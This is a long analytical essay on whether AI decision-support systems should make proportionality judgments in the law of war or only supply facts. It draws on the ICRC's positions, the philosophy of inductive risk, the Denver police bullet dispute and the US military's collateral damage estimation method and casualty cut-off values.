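# Should AI Systems Judge Proportionality or Only Supply the Facts?

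## The proportionality rule, and where its facts end and its judgment begins

The proportionality rule in the law of war forbids an attack on a military target if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker hopes to gain. A commander applying the rule first needs facts, such as how many people live next door to an ammunition store and what a given bomb would do to their house. The commander then has to decide whether that harm is excessive, which is the proportionality judgment.

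Computers already do part of the fact-finding. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to protect people in armed conflict, noted in its April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* that some states have computerised their estimates of civilian casualties, and that commanders use the results as one source of information. Newer systems draw on satellite images, phone signals and social media feeds. Such a system could easily also label an attack "proportionate" or "not proportionate". Lawyers, officers and humanitarian organisations disagree about whether AI systems should make that judgment or only supply the facts. They also disagree about whether anyone can supply the facts without doing some of the judging, a question philosophers of science were debating in the 1950s.

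### The rule and its parts

The standard wording is in Article 51(5)(b) of *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The article prohibits, as indiscriminate, an attack that "may be expected" to kill or injure civilians incidentally, or to damage their property, if the total harm "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The United States and Israel have never ratified the Protocol, but Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, found that state practice has made the same rule binding as customary law, in civil wars as well as in wars between states.

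Article 57 turns the prohibition into duties for those who plan and decide on attacks. They must take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm. They must refrain from an attack if the expected harm is excessive, and cancel it if this becomes apparent later. Planners must also warn civilians if circumstances permit and, as the ICRC summarises the law, choose the target that endangers civilians least when they have a choice. So an attack can pass the proportionality test and still be unlawful, for instance because a smaller bomb was available and would have achieved the same result.

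Expected civilian harm is a forecast. Gillard (2018), in a research paper for the think tank Chatham House, asks both whether the attack will cause the harm and whether the attacker could reasonably have expected it. Which harms belong in the forecast is not fully settled. In June 2016 the ICRC and Université Laval brought about 20 experts from 16 countries to Quebec to discuss the rule. They spent two sessions on which harms to count, and considered mental harm, displacement and "reverberating effects", meaning later consequences such as deaths in a hospital that has lost its electricity (Gisel, *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*).

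Anticipated military advantage is what the attacker gains if the attack works, and the treaty limits it to gains that are concrete and direct. It depends heavily on the situation. Destroying a bridge brings a large advantage when an armoured column is about to cross it and perhaps none a week later. The Quebec experts agreed on this, and most of them contrasted it with civilian harm, where several insisted that "a life is a life" whoever it belongs to. The only exception proposed was medical staff, on the ground that they save other civilians, and the idea met with scepticism.

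The treaty does not define the remaining term, "excessive". Some of the experts regretted that states' military manuals offer so little help with it, but they agreed that the word has its ordinary meaning. The Rome Statute, under which the International Criminal Court tries individuals, makes an attack a war crime only if the harm is "clearly excessive", but armies have to obey the stricter standard, which omits "clearly".

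The main difficulty is that harm and advantage have no common unit. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes tribunal in The Hague described the comparison as one between "unlike quantities and values", a phrase that Gisel quotes. Nobody can subtract five deaths from a destroyed radio mast. Even harm alone is hard to total, because deaths can be added together but harm also includes injuries and wrecked water pumps. An army could invent an exchange rate between lives and radio masts, but the law sets no such rate, and whoever chose it would be making the proportionality judgment for every strike that followed.

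The judgment is still not arbitrary, because people can compare things they cannot measure on one scale, at least when the gap is wide. It is excessive to flatten an occupied apartment block to kill one sentry, but not to crack a few windows to destroy a missile battery. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol acknowledges that some cases leave room for hesitation, and says that the interests of the civilian population should prevail in those cases.

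The words "expected" and "anticipated" also tie the test to what the attacker knew or could have found out beforehand. An attack is unlawful if the commander expects forty civilian deaths for a trivial gain, even if the building turns out to be empty. If careful surveillance showed an empty building but forty people were hiding in the cellar, the attack may have been lawful. A dozen states, including Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom, made declarations to this effect when they ratified the Protocol. This makes strikes hard for outsiders to review, because the relevant facts are those in the commander's file, which is usually secret. Gisel mentions a proposal that armies keep records of these decisions and release them after some years. Software that logs its own estimates would make the records easier to keep, but it would not make armies more likely to release them.

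Lawyers assess a commander's decision by the standard of the reasonable military commander, which is what a competent commander could have concluded with the information available at the time. Under this standard, an officer's sincere belief that the harm was acceptable is no defence if no competent officer could have believed it. A judge also cannot condemn a decision merely because the judge would have decided otherwise. The Quebec experts disagreed about how objective the standard is. One thought it inherently subjective, and another replied that the law cannot possibly prescribe a subjective evaluation. They suggested making the assessment more objective through legal training, access to lawyers and sending hard decisions up the chain of command, among other measures. They also suggested technology, but only to help calculate expected harm.

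Two reasonable commanders can review the same file and disagree about whether an attack is proportionate. This is a problem for anyone building a machine to apply the standard, because if the machine outputs only "proportionate", users can't tell whether the word means that the attack is right, that at least one competent commander could approve it, or that most would.

### Six outputs for one strike

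In an invented case, a militia guides its rocket fire through a radio relay on the upper floor of a house in a small town. A family of five may be sleeping downstairs. An opposing commander plans to drop one bomb on the house at 2 a.m., which would kill everyone inside. A decision-support system, meaning software that informs or advises a human decision-maker but does not itself act, could show the commander any of the following.

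| Output | On the screen | Where somebody's values come in |
|---|---|---|
| Raw imagery | Infrared video of the house from the past two nights | Hardly anywhere, beyond the choice of where to point the camera |
| Occupancy probability | 30% chance that the family is inside at 2 a.m. | In how developers labelled and tested the data |
| Casualty estimate | 1.5 civilian deaths on average | In the choice of which harms to count and how to summarise them |
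| Warning | The estimate exceeds the limit of 1 | In the limit, which a headquarters set |
| Recommendation | Do not strike at 2 a.m. | In the ranking of the options |
| Verdict | The expected harm is excessive | In the proportionality judgment itself |

An information system supplies only factual inputs, so it would stop at the casualty estimate. A recommendation system also recommends what the commander should decide, and a verdict on proportionality counts as a recommendation. So at first glance, evaluation begins just after the casualty estimate.

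The warning is harder to classify because it combines a fact with a judgment. It is a fact that 1.5 is more than 1, but somebody at headquarters made a judgment months earlier by choosing 1 as the threshold, and the software only applies that choice. When a commander sees a red warning at 1.5 and nothing at 0.9, the display looks like arithmetic but also reflects that person's view of how much harm is acceptable.

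Some recommendations are factual claims, and others are judgments. "If you want the relay gone by noon with the fewest deaths, strike at 10 a.m., when the family is out" is a factual claim about how to reach a stated goal, so an information system could make it without overstepping. "Do not strike" requires a judgment about whether destroying the relay is worth the risk. A developer could also replace the verdict "excessive" with a factual claim, such as the prediction that "80% of experienced commanders would refuse this strike", but someone reading it on a screen at 2 a.m. would probably treat it the same way as the verdict.

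Even the casualty estimate involves a choice of presentation, because a single average doesn't show the possible outcomes or their likelihoods. Here, an average of 1.5 deaths means a 30% chance that five people die and a 70% chance that nobody does. A strike certain to kill either one or two people, with both equally likely, would have the same average. Gisel records a suggestion, from a prosecution brief at the Hague tribunal, that commanders should weigh each possible result together with its likelihood, as when a small but near-certain gain stands against a much larger but unlikely harm.

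### Who would stop where

People who want AI systems to supply only the facts would have the machine stop at the casualty estimate. They argue that the duties in Article 57 fall on people, who can answer for their decisions. Some also argue that software which generalises from past data cannot do the case-by-case weighing that the rule demands. The position is also easy to write into a purchasing contract, which should count somewhat in its favour.

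Others would let the machine advise so long as a human decides. Gisel writes that when troops call for fire support, the leader of the operations centre usually decides on the advice of an artillery specialist, a legal adviser and whoever else is available. On this view, if the legal adviser may offer the opinion that an attack is excessive, a program should be allowed to as well. The usual reply is that the commander can question the legal adviser, and that people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it.

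The ICRC's submission of April 2025 is the leading official statement on the question, and it is closer to this second camp than one might expect. Its central sentence is that computer outputs "can inform but must not displace the need for legal determinations". Humans must determine whether an attack is lawful, and they remain accountable for it. The ICRC worries about people launching attacks solely because of what the system produced, and it wants interfaces that let users challenge an output. It would exclude these tools entirely from a few uses, including nuclear command and any system that feeds their recommendations directly into weapons that autonomously target people. But it describes the outputs of decision-support systems as "analyses, recommendations and predictions" and does not object to recommendations as such. Its central sentence seems to permit a screen that reads "proportionate",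 but only if the commander then actually makes the determination.

The ICRC has kept to this position since. In June 2026 its *Frequently asked questions* (2026) on military AI repeated that such systems should support human decisions, not replace them, and welcomed tools that recommend weapons and methods of attack likely to spare civilians, which is the conditional kind of recommendation. It also warned that AI cannot fix an unlawful targeting policy and will probably just spread the damage faster. In October the ICRC published a separate *Frequently asked questions* page on decision-support systems. On 24 November 2026 its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council that no technology "should put the conduct of hostilities beyond the limits of human control" (*ICRC president*).

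A third group doubts that there is a clear line between facts and judgment at which a system could stop. Geairon (2026), in *Deciding under algorithms*, argues that decision-support systems leave the legal rules unchanged but alter what a commander can foresee, and so "recalibrate the factual basis of legal judgment". If a system maps which pumps depend on which substation, the loss of a town's water becomes an expected harm of bombing the substation, and the commander has to weigh it. If the system has no data on pumps, a commander who relies on it may never think of them. Either way, the software affects the result of the proportionality judgment without making that judgment itself.

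Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) draws the most drastic conclusion, calling for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states have put safeguards such as meaningful human control in place. It objects both to machine recommendations and to what it calls "insight", meaning inferences that a system draws from data. An officer who cannot test such an inference is applying the law to information that may be wrong in ways the interface does not show. On this view, a bad estimate of the probability that a building is occupied is dangerous even if the system gives no verdict on proportionality.

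Some lawyers reject the premise that a human must judge proportionality. They read Article 57 as requiring an analysis without specifying who, or what, must carry it out. If a machine one day does the analysis as well as a good commander, they see no legal reason to stop it. The ICRC answers that the law binds the humans who use the system, not the system itself, so a human still has to make the determination.

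### Whether anyone can report only the facts

The philosopher Richard Rudner set out the basic problem in a 1953 paper, "The Scientist *Qua* Scientist Makes Value Judgments". Evidence never fully proves a hypothesis, he argued, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Accepting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job, so judging how bad each kind of error would be is part of it too. Philosophers now call the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one "inductive risk".

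A little algebra shows how the choice works. Return to the house with the relay, and suppose that the system has to label it either "occupied" or "empty". Let p be the probability that the family is inside. Labelling an empty house "occupied" is a false alarm, and costs something because the army delays or abandons a useful strike. Labelling an occupied house "empty" is a miss, and costs more because the family dies without having figured in anybody's estimate. Correct labels cost nothing. The average cost of saying "occupied" is then (1 − p) × C_false alarm, and the average cost of saying "empty" is p × C_miss. The label "occupied" is the better bet when

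p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false alarm,

which rearranges to

p > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss).

The fraction on the right is the threshold, the probability at which the label switches, and it depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 19, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%, and a house with a 30% chance of being occupied counts as occupied. If the two errors cost the same, the threshold is 50% and the same house counts as empty.

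But a false alarm means losing military advantage and a miss means losing lives, and the two have no common unit. Whoever chose the numbers 1 and 19 had to put them on one scale. So a label as simple as "occupied" can contain a small proportionality judgment, made by whoever configured the software. It is not quite the judgment the rule requires, since it concerns how bad it is to be wrong about who is there, rather than whether five deaths are too many for a relay, but both weigh lives against military advantage.

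The Protocol gives some guidance on which error is worse. Under Article 50(1), a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Under Article 52(3), a house or school is presumed, in case of doubt, not to be in military use. Both rules concern status, not head counts, and neither puts a number on "doubt". But they suggest that the drafters thought it worse to mistake a civilian for a fighter than to mistake a fighter for a civilian, and a system that treats the two errors as equal would be hard to reconcile with them.

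Richard Jeffrey thought Rudner had misdescribed the scientist's job. In a 1956 reply, he argued that scientists should report how probable hypotheses are, rather than accept or reject them, and leave the acting to others. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor about to inoculate a child and a vet about to inoculate a monkey need different degrees of assurance, so both can use a probability from the laboratory, but a single verdict of "accepted" or "rejected" can't suit both.

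This is the purest form of the facts-only position, and it is very good engineering advice. If a hundred houses each have a 20% chance of holding a family of five, a system with a 50% threshold labels them all empty and forecasts no deaths, while a system with a 5% threshold labels them all occupied and forecasts 500. If the army struck every house, about twenty would have families in them and about 100 people would die. Calculating with the probabilities directly gives that figure, but a threshold loses information by reducing each probability to a yes or no. However, an officer who has to consider two hundred houses before dawn will want a map in red and green, and the programmer who decides which probabilities count as green will have set a threshold that the commander didn't choose.

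Rudner anticipated this objection. He wrote that reporting a probability of 30% means accepting another hypothesis, that the probability is 30%, and the evidence for that hypothesis is also incomplete. Jeffrey replied that having a degree of belief is not the same as accepting a statement about it. This seems right for people, who can have a hunch without first checking it, but Rudner's point looks stronger for software. An engineer decided that the occupancy model was accurate enough to release, based on its error rate on a set of test images. That was a yes-or-no decision, and how accurate the model had to be depended on what would happen if it was wrong.

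Heather Douglas extended the argument to laboratory work in a 2000 paper, "Inductive Risk and Values in Science". One of her cases was a 1978 study of rats fed dioxin. Pathologists re-examined the rats' liver slides in 1980 and 1990, and counted the tumours differently each time. Some slides are borderline, and a pathologist who calls them malignant risks needless regulation, while one who calls them benign risks leaving people exposed to a poison. Reporting a careful probability at the end of the paper does not remove these judgments, because the data used to calculate it already depend on them.

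Training an occupancy model involves judgments like those about the borderline slides. People label grey smudges in infrared footage as a person, a goat or a warm stove. If their instructions are to leave out doubtful smudges, the finished system may report 20% for the house with the relay instead of 30%. Neither the commander nor the family downstairs will see those instructions. In her 2009 book, *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal*, Douglas proposed that values may help settle how much evidence is enough, but may not replace evidence. By that standard, a labeller may reasonably lean towards "person" because overlooking a child is much worse than counting a goat as a person, but nobody may lower the estimate from 30% to 10% because the relay is important.

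Douglas seems to be right that values affect even the estimated probability that a house is occupied. But we can still test that estimate by checking whether roughly three in ten of all the houses the system put at 30% had people in them. We can only compare a verdict of "not excessive" with other people's judgments. This difference is the best reason to treat the two outputs differently, even if the line between them is blurred.

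Hardly anyone can run the test during a war. The ICRC points out that reliable data are extremely hard to get in a conflict, that enemies deceive on purpose, and that training data can lose their value soon after the fighting starts. To check whether its 30% estimates come true about 30% of the time, an army would have to go back and find out who was in the houses it bombed and the ones it spared, but the bombed houses are destroyed and nobody visits the others.

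## The Denver bullet dispute, where experts rated facts and officials set weights

It may still help to ask experts what is likely to happen and officials how much it matters, even if nobody can remove every value from an estimate. The psychologist Kenneth Hammond and his colleague Leonard Adelman tried this in a dispute over police bullets in Denver and published the result in *Science* in 1976 as "Science, Values, and Human Judgment". Their work became the best-known practical attempt to separate facts from values by formula. A decision-support system could apply the same formula to a list of possible strikes.

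### The quarrel and the method

In 1974 the Denver Police Department decided to change its handgun ammunition. The police said the conventional round-nosed bullet lacked "stopping effectiveness", so a person hit by it might still shoot back. The chief recommended a hollow-point bullet, which flattens on impact. Its supporters said it would penetrate less, ricochet less and stop people more reliably. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others replied that hollow-points were just dum-dums, the expanding bullets that countries had banned from war in 1899, and that they caused far more injury. A bill, *Ordinance to Prohibit the Use of Hollow-Pointed Ammunition by Denver Police* (1974), would have banned them. Other cities were having the same argument, and the National Bureau of Standards' *An Evaluation of Police Handgun Ammunition* (1975) compared the available rounds by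 "relative incapacitation", or stopping power.

Public hearings followed, and both sides found ballistics experts to support them, as the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979) recounts in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. Hammond and Adelman thought the trouble was that everyone argued for or against a particular bullet. Someone who argued for the hollow-point was making a claim about both ballistics and how much injury to a suspect is acceptable to protect an officer, and listeners couldn't tell how much of the disagreement was about each. As a result, politicians and ballistics experts were each making judgments that belonged to the other, and making them poorly.

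The two researchers first asked the policymakers what they cared about in a bullet. Their answers covered three dimensions: stopping effectiveness (the probability that someone hit in the torso could not return fire), the probability of serious injury, and the probability of harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each dimension without judging how much each dimension mattered. The last step was to weight the dimensions and add up the weighted ratings.

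The ratings were informative even before anyone weighted them. Ratings for injury and for danger to bystanders rose and fell almost together, because both depend largely on how deeply a bullet penetrates. Stopping effectiveness depends largely on the width of the entry wound. A bullet that made a wide, shallow wound could therefore be both more effective and less harmful, although both camps had argued as if a more effective bullet had to be more harmful.

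The policymakers could not agree on the weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal ones. The bullet with the highest total stopped people more effectively than the standard bullet and was less likely to injure them seriously or to threaten bystanders. It was also less likely to cause injury than the chief's hollow-point. Dawes quotes Hammond and Adelman as saying that "the City Council and all other parties concerned" accepted it, and the police put it into use. Hammond and Adelman were reporting on their own success, but Dhami and Mumpower (2018) give the same account in *Kenneth R. Hammond's Contributions to the Study of Judgment and Decision Making*. The bullet's acceptance shows that the parties stopped fighting, but not that fewer people in Denver were badly hurt.

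### How the weighted sum works

The formula is

score = w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂ + w₃ × r₃,

where each r is the experts' rating of a bullet on one dimension and each w is the weight that the officials give to that dimension. The weights add up to 1. In the invented example below, ratings run from 0 to 10 and a higher rating is always better, so a bullet that rarely causes serious injury scores high on "mildness".

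| Invented bullet | Stopping | Mildness | Bystander safety | Score with equal weights | Score with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 5 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 8 | 6.7 | 6.0 |
| Old bullet | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

B wins with equal weights, and A wins when stopping gets most of the weight, even though the facts about the bullets are the same. If the two kinds of harm share the remaining weight, A overtakes B when stopping's weight passes 3/7, or about 43%. Two councillors who disagree about A and B can now find out whether they disagree about ballistics or about whether stopping should get more than 43% of the weight. More tests would help only with the disagreement about ballistics.

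The old bullet is worse than both A and B on every dimension, so it scores below them whatever the weights. Economists say that A and B are on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other option is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Dawes mentions in a footnote that only eight of the real bullets were on the frontier, so any sensible weighting would have chosen one of those eight. Denver's standard bullet was not one of them, because the winning bullet was better on all three dimensions.

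This makes the case weaker evidence for the value of weighting than it first appears. Someone who cared only about officers and someone who cared only about bystanders could both prefer the new bullet to the standard one, so the weights mattered only for choosing among the eight bullets. The agreement in Denver seems to have come in good part from the discovery that the city had been using a bad bullet.

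### Whose weights they were

Dhami and Mumpower summarise the general lesson Adelman drew in 1988. A policy involves value judgments about what ought to be, factual judgments about what is or will be, and evaluative judgments that combine them into a decision. Policymakers should be responsible for the values and technical experts for the facts, while analytical methods can and should combine the two. "Excessive" is an evaluative judgment, so the Denver method would allow a machine to give that verdict, provided that accountable people had written down the weights first. Confining the machine to factual inputs is a different position, though people often defend both with the same slogan about separating facts from values.

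Writing the weights down makes them easier to challenge. A resident who thinks the city cares too little about bystanders can demand a bigger number and vote against the councillors who refuse. Hammond, Harvey and Hastie (1992), in *Making Better Use of Scientific Knowledge*, argued that failing to separate "truth" from "justice" by explicit methods wastes knowledge and causes needless disputes.

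A formula also applies its weights consistently, which people do not. Dhami and Mumpower describe experiments in which researchers paired people who weighted the same evidence differently and had them work through a series of problems together. Their weightings gradually converged, but they still disagreed because each applied the new weighting less consistently than the old one. Two officers who hold the same principles might likewise disagree about a strike.

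Dawes also recalls proposing a points system for sharing out fellowship cuts at the University of Oregon in 1970. He was told that "you can't systemize human judgment". Six months later the committee adopted such a system, after realising it could not defend cutting people's fellowships on intuition.

In Denver, however, two researchers supplied the weights after the accountable officials failed to agree on them. The officials accepted the resulting bullet and could be blamed for it, but a councillor who was asked why serious injury counted for exactly a third could only have replied that the researchers suggested it. The weights were visible, but it's much less clear that they represented anyone's own judgment.

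Equal weights were not neutral either. Because injury and danger to bystanders rose and fell almost together, giving each of the three dimensions a third put about two-thirds of the weight on harm and one-third on stopping. If the policymakers had named a single "harm" dimension, equal weights would have given harm and stopping half each. In the invented example, replacing the scores for mildness and bystander safety with their average gives A 6.75 and B 6.25, so A wins instead of B. The result of equal weighting therefore depends on whether harm is counted as one dimension or two.

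The scales matter as much as the list. Dawes warns that adding up unlike variables with equal weights is "nonsensical" unless they are first standardised, which means measuring each rating's distance from the average in units of the typical spread. But the spread depends on which bullets are in the catalogue. Suppose that stopping probabilities typically vary by 10 percentage points and injury probabilities by 5. Equal weights then treat one point of injury as worth two points of stopping. If manufacturers bring out a few very destructive bullets and the spread in injury rises to 10 points, one point of injury is worth only one point of stopping. The new bullets would thus halve how much the city counts suspects' injuries relative to officers' safety, even if no one in the city had changed their views.

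Philosophers of science make the broader version of this objection. According to *Managing Value-Laden Judgements in Regulatory Science and Risk Assessment* (2019), choices about what to ask, how to design a study and how to frame its findings are value-laden whenever they have ethically or socially important consequences. Hammond and Adelman partly answered this objection by taking their dimensions from the policymakers instead of inventing them. But a method that compares bullets cannot account for the view that the police should shoot less often. The ratings also carry inductive risk, just as an occupancy estimate does.

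*Science, Policy, and the Transparency of Values* (2014) argues that scientists should disclose where values entered their work rather than promise to keep them out. In Denver, that would have meant publishing the reasons for the experts' rating scales along with the weights. This approach gives up the claim that the experts' ratings are purely factual, but keeps the better part of the Denver argument, that people can only contest values they can see.

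### The fixed rate of exchange

A weighted sum also fixes the rate at which one good trades off against another. With equal weights, one extra point of stopping always makes up for one lost point of mildness, whether mildness falls from 9 to 8 or from 1 to 0, though few people think about serious harm that way. The sum can also rule out compromises. If three bullets are rated 10 and 0, 0 and 10, and 4 and 4 on stopping and mildness, the balanced bullet scores 4 whatever the weights, while one of the extreme bullets always scores at least 5. A council that wanted the balanced bullet could not get it by adjusting the weights.

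Hammond later admitted that he had overemphasised multiple regression, the statistical technique that produces weighted sums, and said that nothing in his framework required it. He was talking about how to describe people's judgments, not how a city should choose bullets, but a city doesn't have to use a weighted sum either. It could count each further step towards serious injury more heavily than the one before. However, officials would then have to agree on a curve for each dimension, and those in Denver could not agree on three weights.

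Dawes has a different defence, that the exact weights often hardly matter. If X and Y are standardised and uncorrelated, the scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, even though the weights are reversed. He also shows that equal weights can beat human judges. In one study, students tried to predict the first-year grades of 90 psychology graduate students from ten variables, and their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real grades. Adding the standardised variables gave a correlation of 0.60.

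That reassurance does not apply to hard choices between values. Dawes notes that the robustness holds as long as the variables are not negatively correlated. If their correlation is r, the correlation between the two scores is (4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r), which falls to zero when r is −0.8. On a Pareto frontier with two dimensions, more of one good always means less of the other, so weights matter most among the options that remain after the experts' ratings. The grades at the end of the year also showed which weights had predicted well, but there is no later result to show how much an injury should have counted.

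### What a commander would have to supply

In the invented example of the house with the radio relay, a strike at 2 a.m. has an expected toll of 1.5 civilian deaths, and the family is out at 10 a.m. If the militia will not fire before then, waiting gives the same military result with fewer deaths. The 2 a.m. strike can then be ruled out, as the old bullet was, without anyone weighing civilian lives against military advantage.

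Suppose that the relay would guide 40 more rockets before 10 a.m. The commander would have to say which harms count, how many prevented rockets are worth one expected civilian death, and whether that rate changes as the deaths increase. An expert or a program can forecast the number of rockets, but rating the military advantage 7 out of 10 requires a judgement about how much those rockets matter, so the commander would have to take responsibility for that rating too. Equal weights would not avoid these choices, because standardising lives and rockets would make the value of a life depend on which other strikes were on the list.

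Even then the sum would only rank the options. Dawes defends linear models partly because most social choices are comparative, and Denver's was, since its officers were going to carry some kind of bullet. But the proportionality rule can forbid every strike on the list. A system could include "do not strike" as an option with no advantage and no harm, but zero on a standardised rating marks the average rather than the absence of advantage or harm. The commander would have to add a cut-off between acceptable and excessive harm, and nothing in the law places it where a weighted sum turns negative.

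A commander who could not name a rate might still reveal one through decisions. In a study Hammond published in 1955, ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from their responses to inkblots. Equations fitted to each clinician's estimates for half the patients predicted that clinician's estimates for the other half, with a median correlation of 0.85. Hammond and a colleague later built a computer program, POLICY, that let people compare their weightings and see the effects of changing them. An army could fit the same kind of equation to a commander's decisions about practice strikes. This would show the commander's weights but give no reason to think they were right.

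Headquarters could instead set the weights in advance. *Challenging the Human-in-the-Loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (2024) models this arrangement for civilian uses. A "strategic decision-maker" selects an algorithm that maximises an objective plus a weighted sum of social values, and a separate "practical decision-maker" works with the algorithm. In an army, a commander who overrode the weights would be undoing headquarters' policy, but one who always followed them would hardly be making the legal determination that the ICRC requires of humans.

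The weights would probably also be secret, because an enemy who knew them could work out how many civilians to keep beside each launcher to deter a strike. In Denver, critics of the hollow-point bullet were parties to the settlement, but civilians living near a military target would have no say in the weights and could not vote out the people who set them. Lawyers and senior officers could still inspect the weights, which would provide some accountability, though to far fewer people.

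A more modest use of the method leaves the weight blank and has the machine calculate the weight at which the answer changes. For the relay, the screen could show that striking at 2 a.m. is better than waiting only if preventing about 27 guided rockets is worth a civilian death (40 divided by 1.5). The commander would have to judge that trade-off directly and could not mistake headquarters' values for arithmetic. But the commander would be setting the weight in the middle of the night with one target in view, and might set a different one the next night.

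## American collateral damage estimates and casualty cut-off values

The US military has already tried letting headquarters set the terms of the trade-off in advance. For years its analysts used a standard method to forecast the civilian casualties of a planned strike, and commanders compared the forecast with a casualty cut-off value set by their superiors. If the forecast exceeded the cut-off, someone more senior had to approve the strike. In practice the forecast involved value choices, and the cut-off seems to have replaced some of the judgment about whether a strike was acceptable. On paper, the forecast was factual and the cut-off only determined who would make that judgment.

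### From a target to a casualty estimate

The fullest public account of the method is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's instruction to US forces, *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), which a classified version has since replaced. It summarizes the method in five questions. Commanders must ask whether anyone has positively identified the target, whether civilians or protected objects are within range of the weapon, and whether a different weapon or method would spare them and still accomplish the mission. If no alternative would, they must ask how many casualties to expect. The fifth question is whether the harm is excessive for the advantage gained and whether a higher level of command must make the decision.

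An analyst starts by outlining the target on an image, and has to warn the commander if the image is more than 90 days old. The analyst then checks for homes, schools and other civilian objects within a set distance of the target, called the collateral effects radius. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the analysis ends. This first radius is very crude because it covers almost every conventional weapon in the US inventory, so a target in a town will nearly always need more analysis.

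There are up to four more levels. Level 2 uses a radius for guided weapons in general, and Level 3 uses one for the particular weapon and fuze. Level 4 also considers how well neighbouring buildings would withstand the blast, and normally requires a bomb to explode underground or inside the target, so that earth or walls absorb the fragments. Analysts can also shift the aiming point or take account of a wall that would shield a house. Each level tends to shrink the danger area but leaves the pilot fewer options, which makes the mission riskier.

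The radii depend on physics and on a decision about where the danger area ends. Up to Level 3, it ends where an unprotected person standing in the open in a summer uniform has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. A 5% limit would have produced larger areas and fewer "low" estimates. The Joint Chiefs describe these limits as "acceptable", which is an evaluation made before anyone counts civilians.

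The counting happens only at Level 5. A target reaches this level if the analyst cannot clear the danger area of civilian objects, if there are human shields, or if the target itself has both military and civilian uses, as a house with a militia's radio relay upstairs presumably would. For each building, the formula is

casualty estimate = (affected floor area ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor.

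The number of people comes from a table that lists more than two dozen kinds of building, including apartment blocks, schools, hospitals and foundries. Each kind has separate figures for day, night and special events such as religious holidays. If analysts have better information, such as from watching people come and go, they can use that instead. The casualty factor is 1 for people outdoors and for people in buildings that the inner half of the radius reaches, and 0.25 for people in buildings that only the outer half reaches.

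Suppose that an ammunition store stands near a school and a house. The figures here are invented.

| Building | Affected area (sq ft) | People per 1,000 sq ft, day / night | Casualty factor | Day estimate | Night estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School | 1,500 | 20 / 0 | 0.25 | 7.5 | 0 |
| House | 1,000 | 2 / 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Total, rounded up | | | | 10 | 4 |

If the cut-off value is 5, the analyst rates the target "low" and adds the restriction "Night attack only". If it is 3, the target is "high" at any hour, and the decision goes to the defense secretary or the president unless they have delegated it. If it is 10, the target is "low" at any hour. The school, the house and the bomb are the same in all three cases, so a commander who hears at Level 5 that collateral damage is "low" learns only that the forecast is within a limit somebody else chose.

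### What the estimate leaves out

The Joint Chiefs warn commanders that the method is not an exact science, and tell analysts never to present its output as a precise casualty count. The method assumes that weapons work as designed. It leaves out passing cars and pedestrians whose presence nobody can predict, as well as secondary explosions, such as those from a hidden weapons store. Tank guns and many aircraft cannon are exempt from it. When time is short, aircrew or troops on the ground can make a rougher "field" estimate, typically by word of mouth.

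The most damaging admission, in a footnote, is that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentifying the target. A better casualty estimate, from AI or anything else, would not fix this. An analyst can correctly count everyone in the houses around a supposed command post, but the count is little help if the building is actually a wedding hall.

A strike in Mosul on 17 March 2017 shows how the other omissions can lead to civilian deaths. According to the trade publication Defense Daily, US forces dropped a 558-pound bomb on a building to kill two snipers on the second floor. The bomb killed them but also set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days. The general who approved the strike did not know that the civilians were inside, and the investigating officer concluded that the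 general would have refused if he had known. No cut-off value could have stopped this strike, because a cut-off is applied to the number of deaths forecast.

The method treats indirect harm unevenly. If a strike might release toxic chemicals or breach a raised canal, specialist agencies estimate the casualties, and the analyst adds them to the total. But casualties from loss of electricity are not estimated or added. Analysts must count power lines that serve civilians as protected objects and try to spare them. If they cannot, and nothing else is nearby, the estimate is still "5 Low".

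The formula counts people within reach of blast and fragments, so it leaves out a patient whose ventilator stops, or a family that drinks from a river because the pumping station has no power. The experts in Quebec discussed these "reverberating effects", and a commander may have to weigh them whatever the worksheet shows. They are hard to forecast because they depend on things like spare generators and repair crews, but leaving them out of the total has the same effect as forecasting that nobody will die of them, which is often a bad forecast. Software that learned to reproduce the worksheet would repeat the omission on every target.

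### The cut-off value and its history

Adams (2017), then a US Army major, defines the cut-off value as the maximum number of possible civilian casualties per strike within a decision-maker's authority, so officially it is a rule about who decides. The defense secretary or the president set the value for each operation, and if they had not, regional commanders did. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* described tiers of approval, in which strikes with higher casualty forecasts needed approval from more senior officials. It also reported that there was no clear-cut way to set the numbers, which depended on strategy, law and the subjective assessments of soldiers, lawyers and officials.

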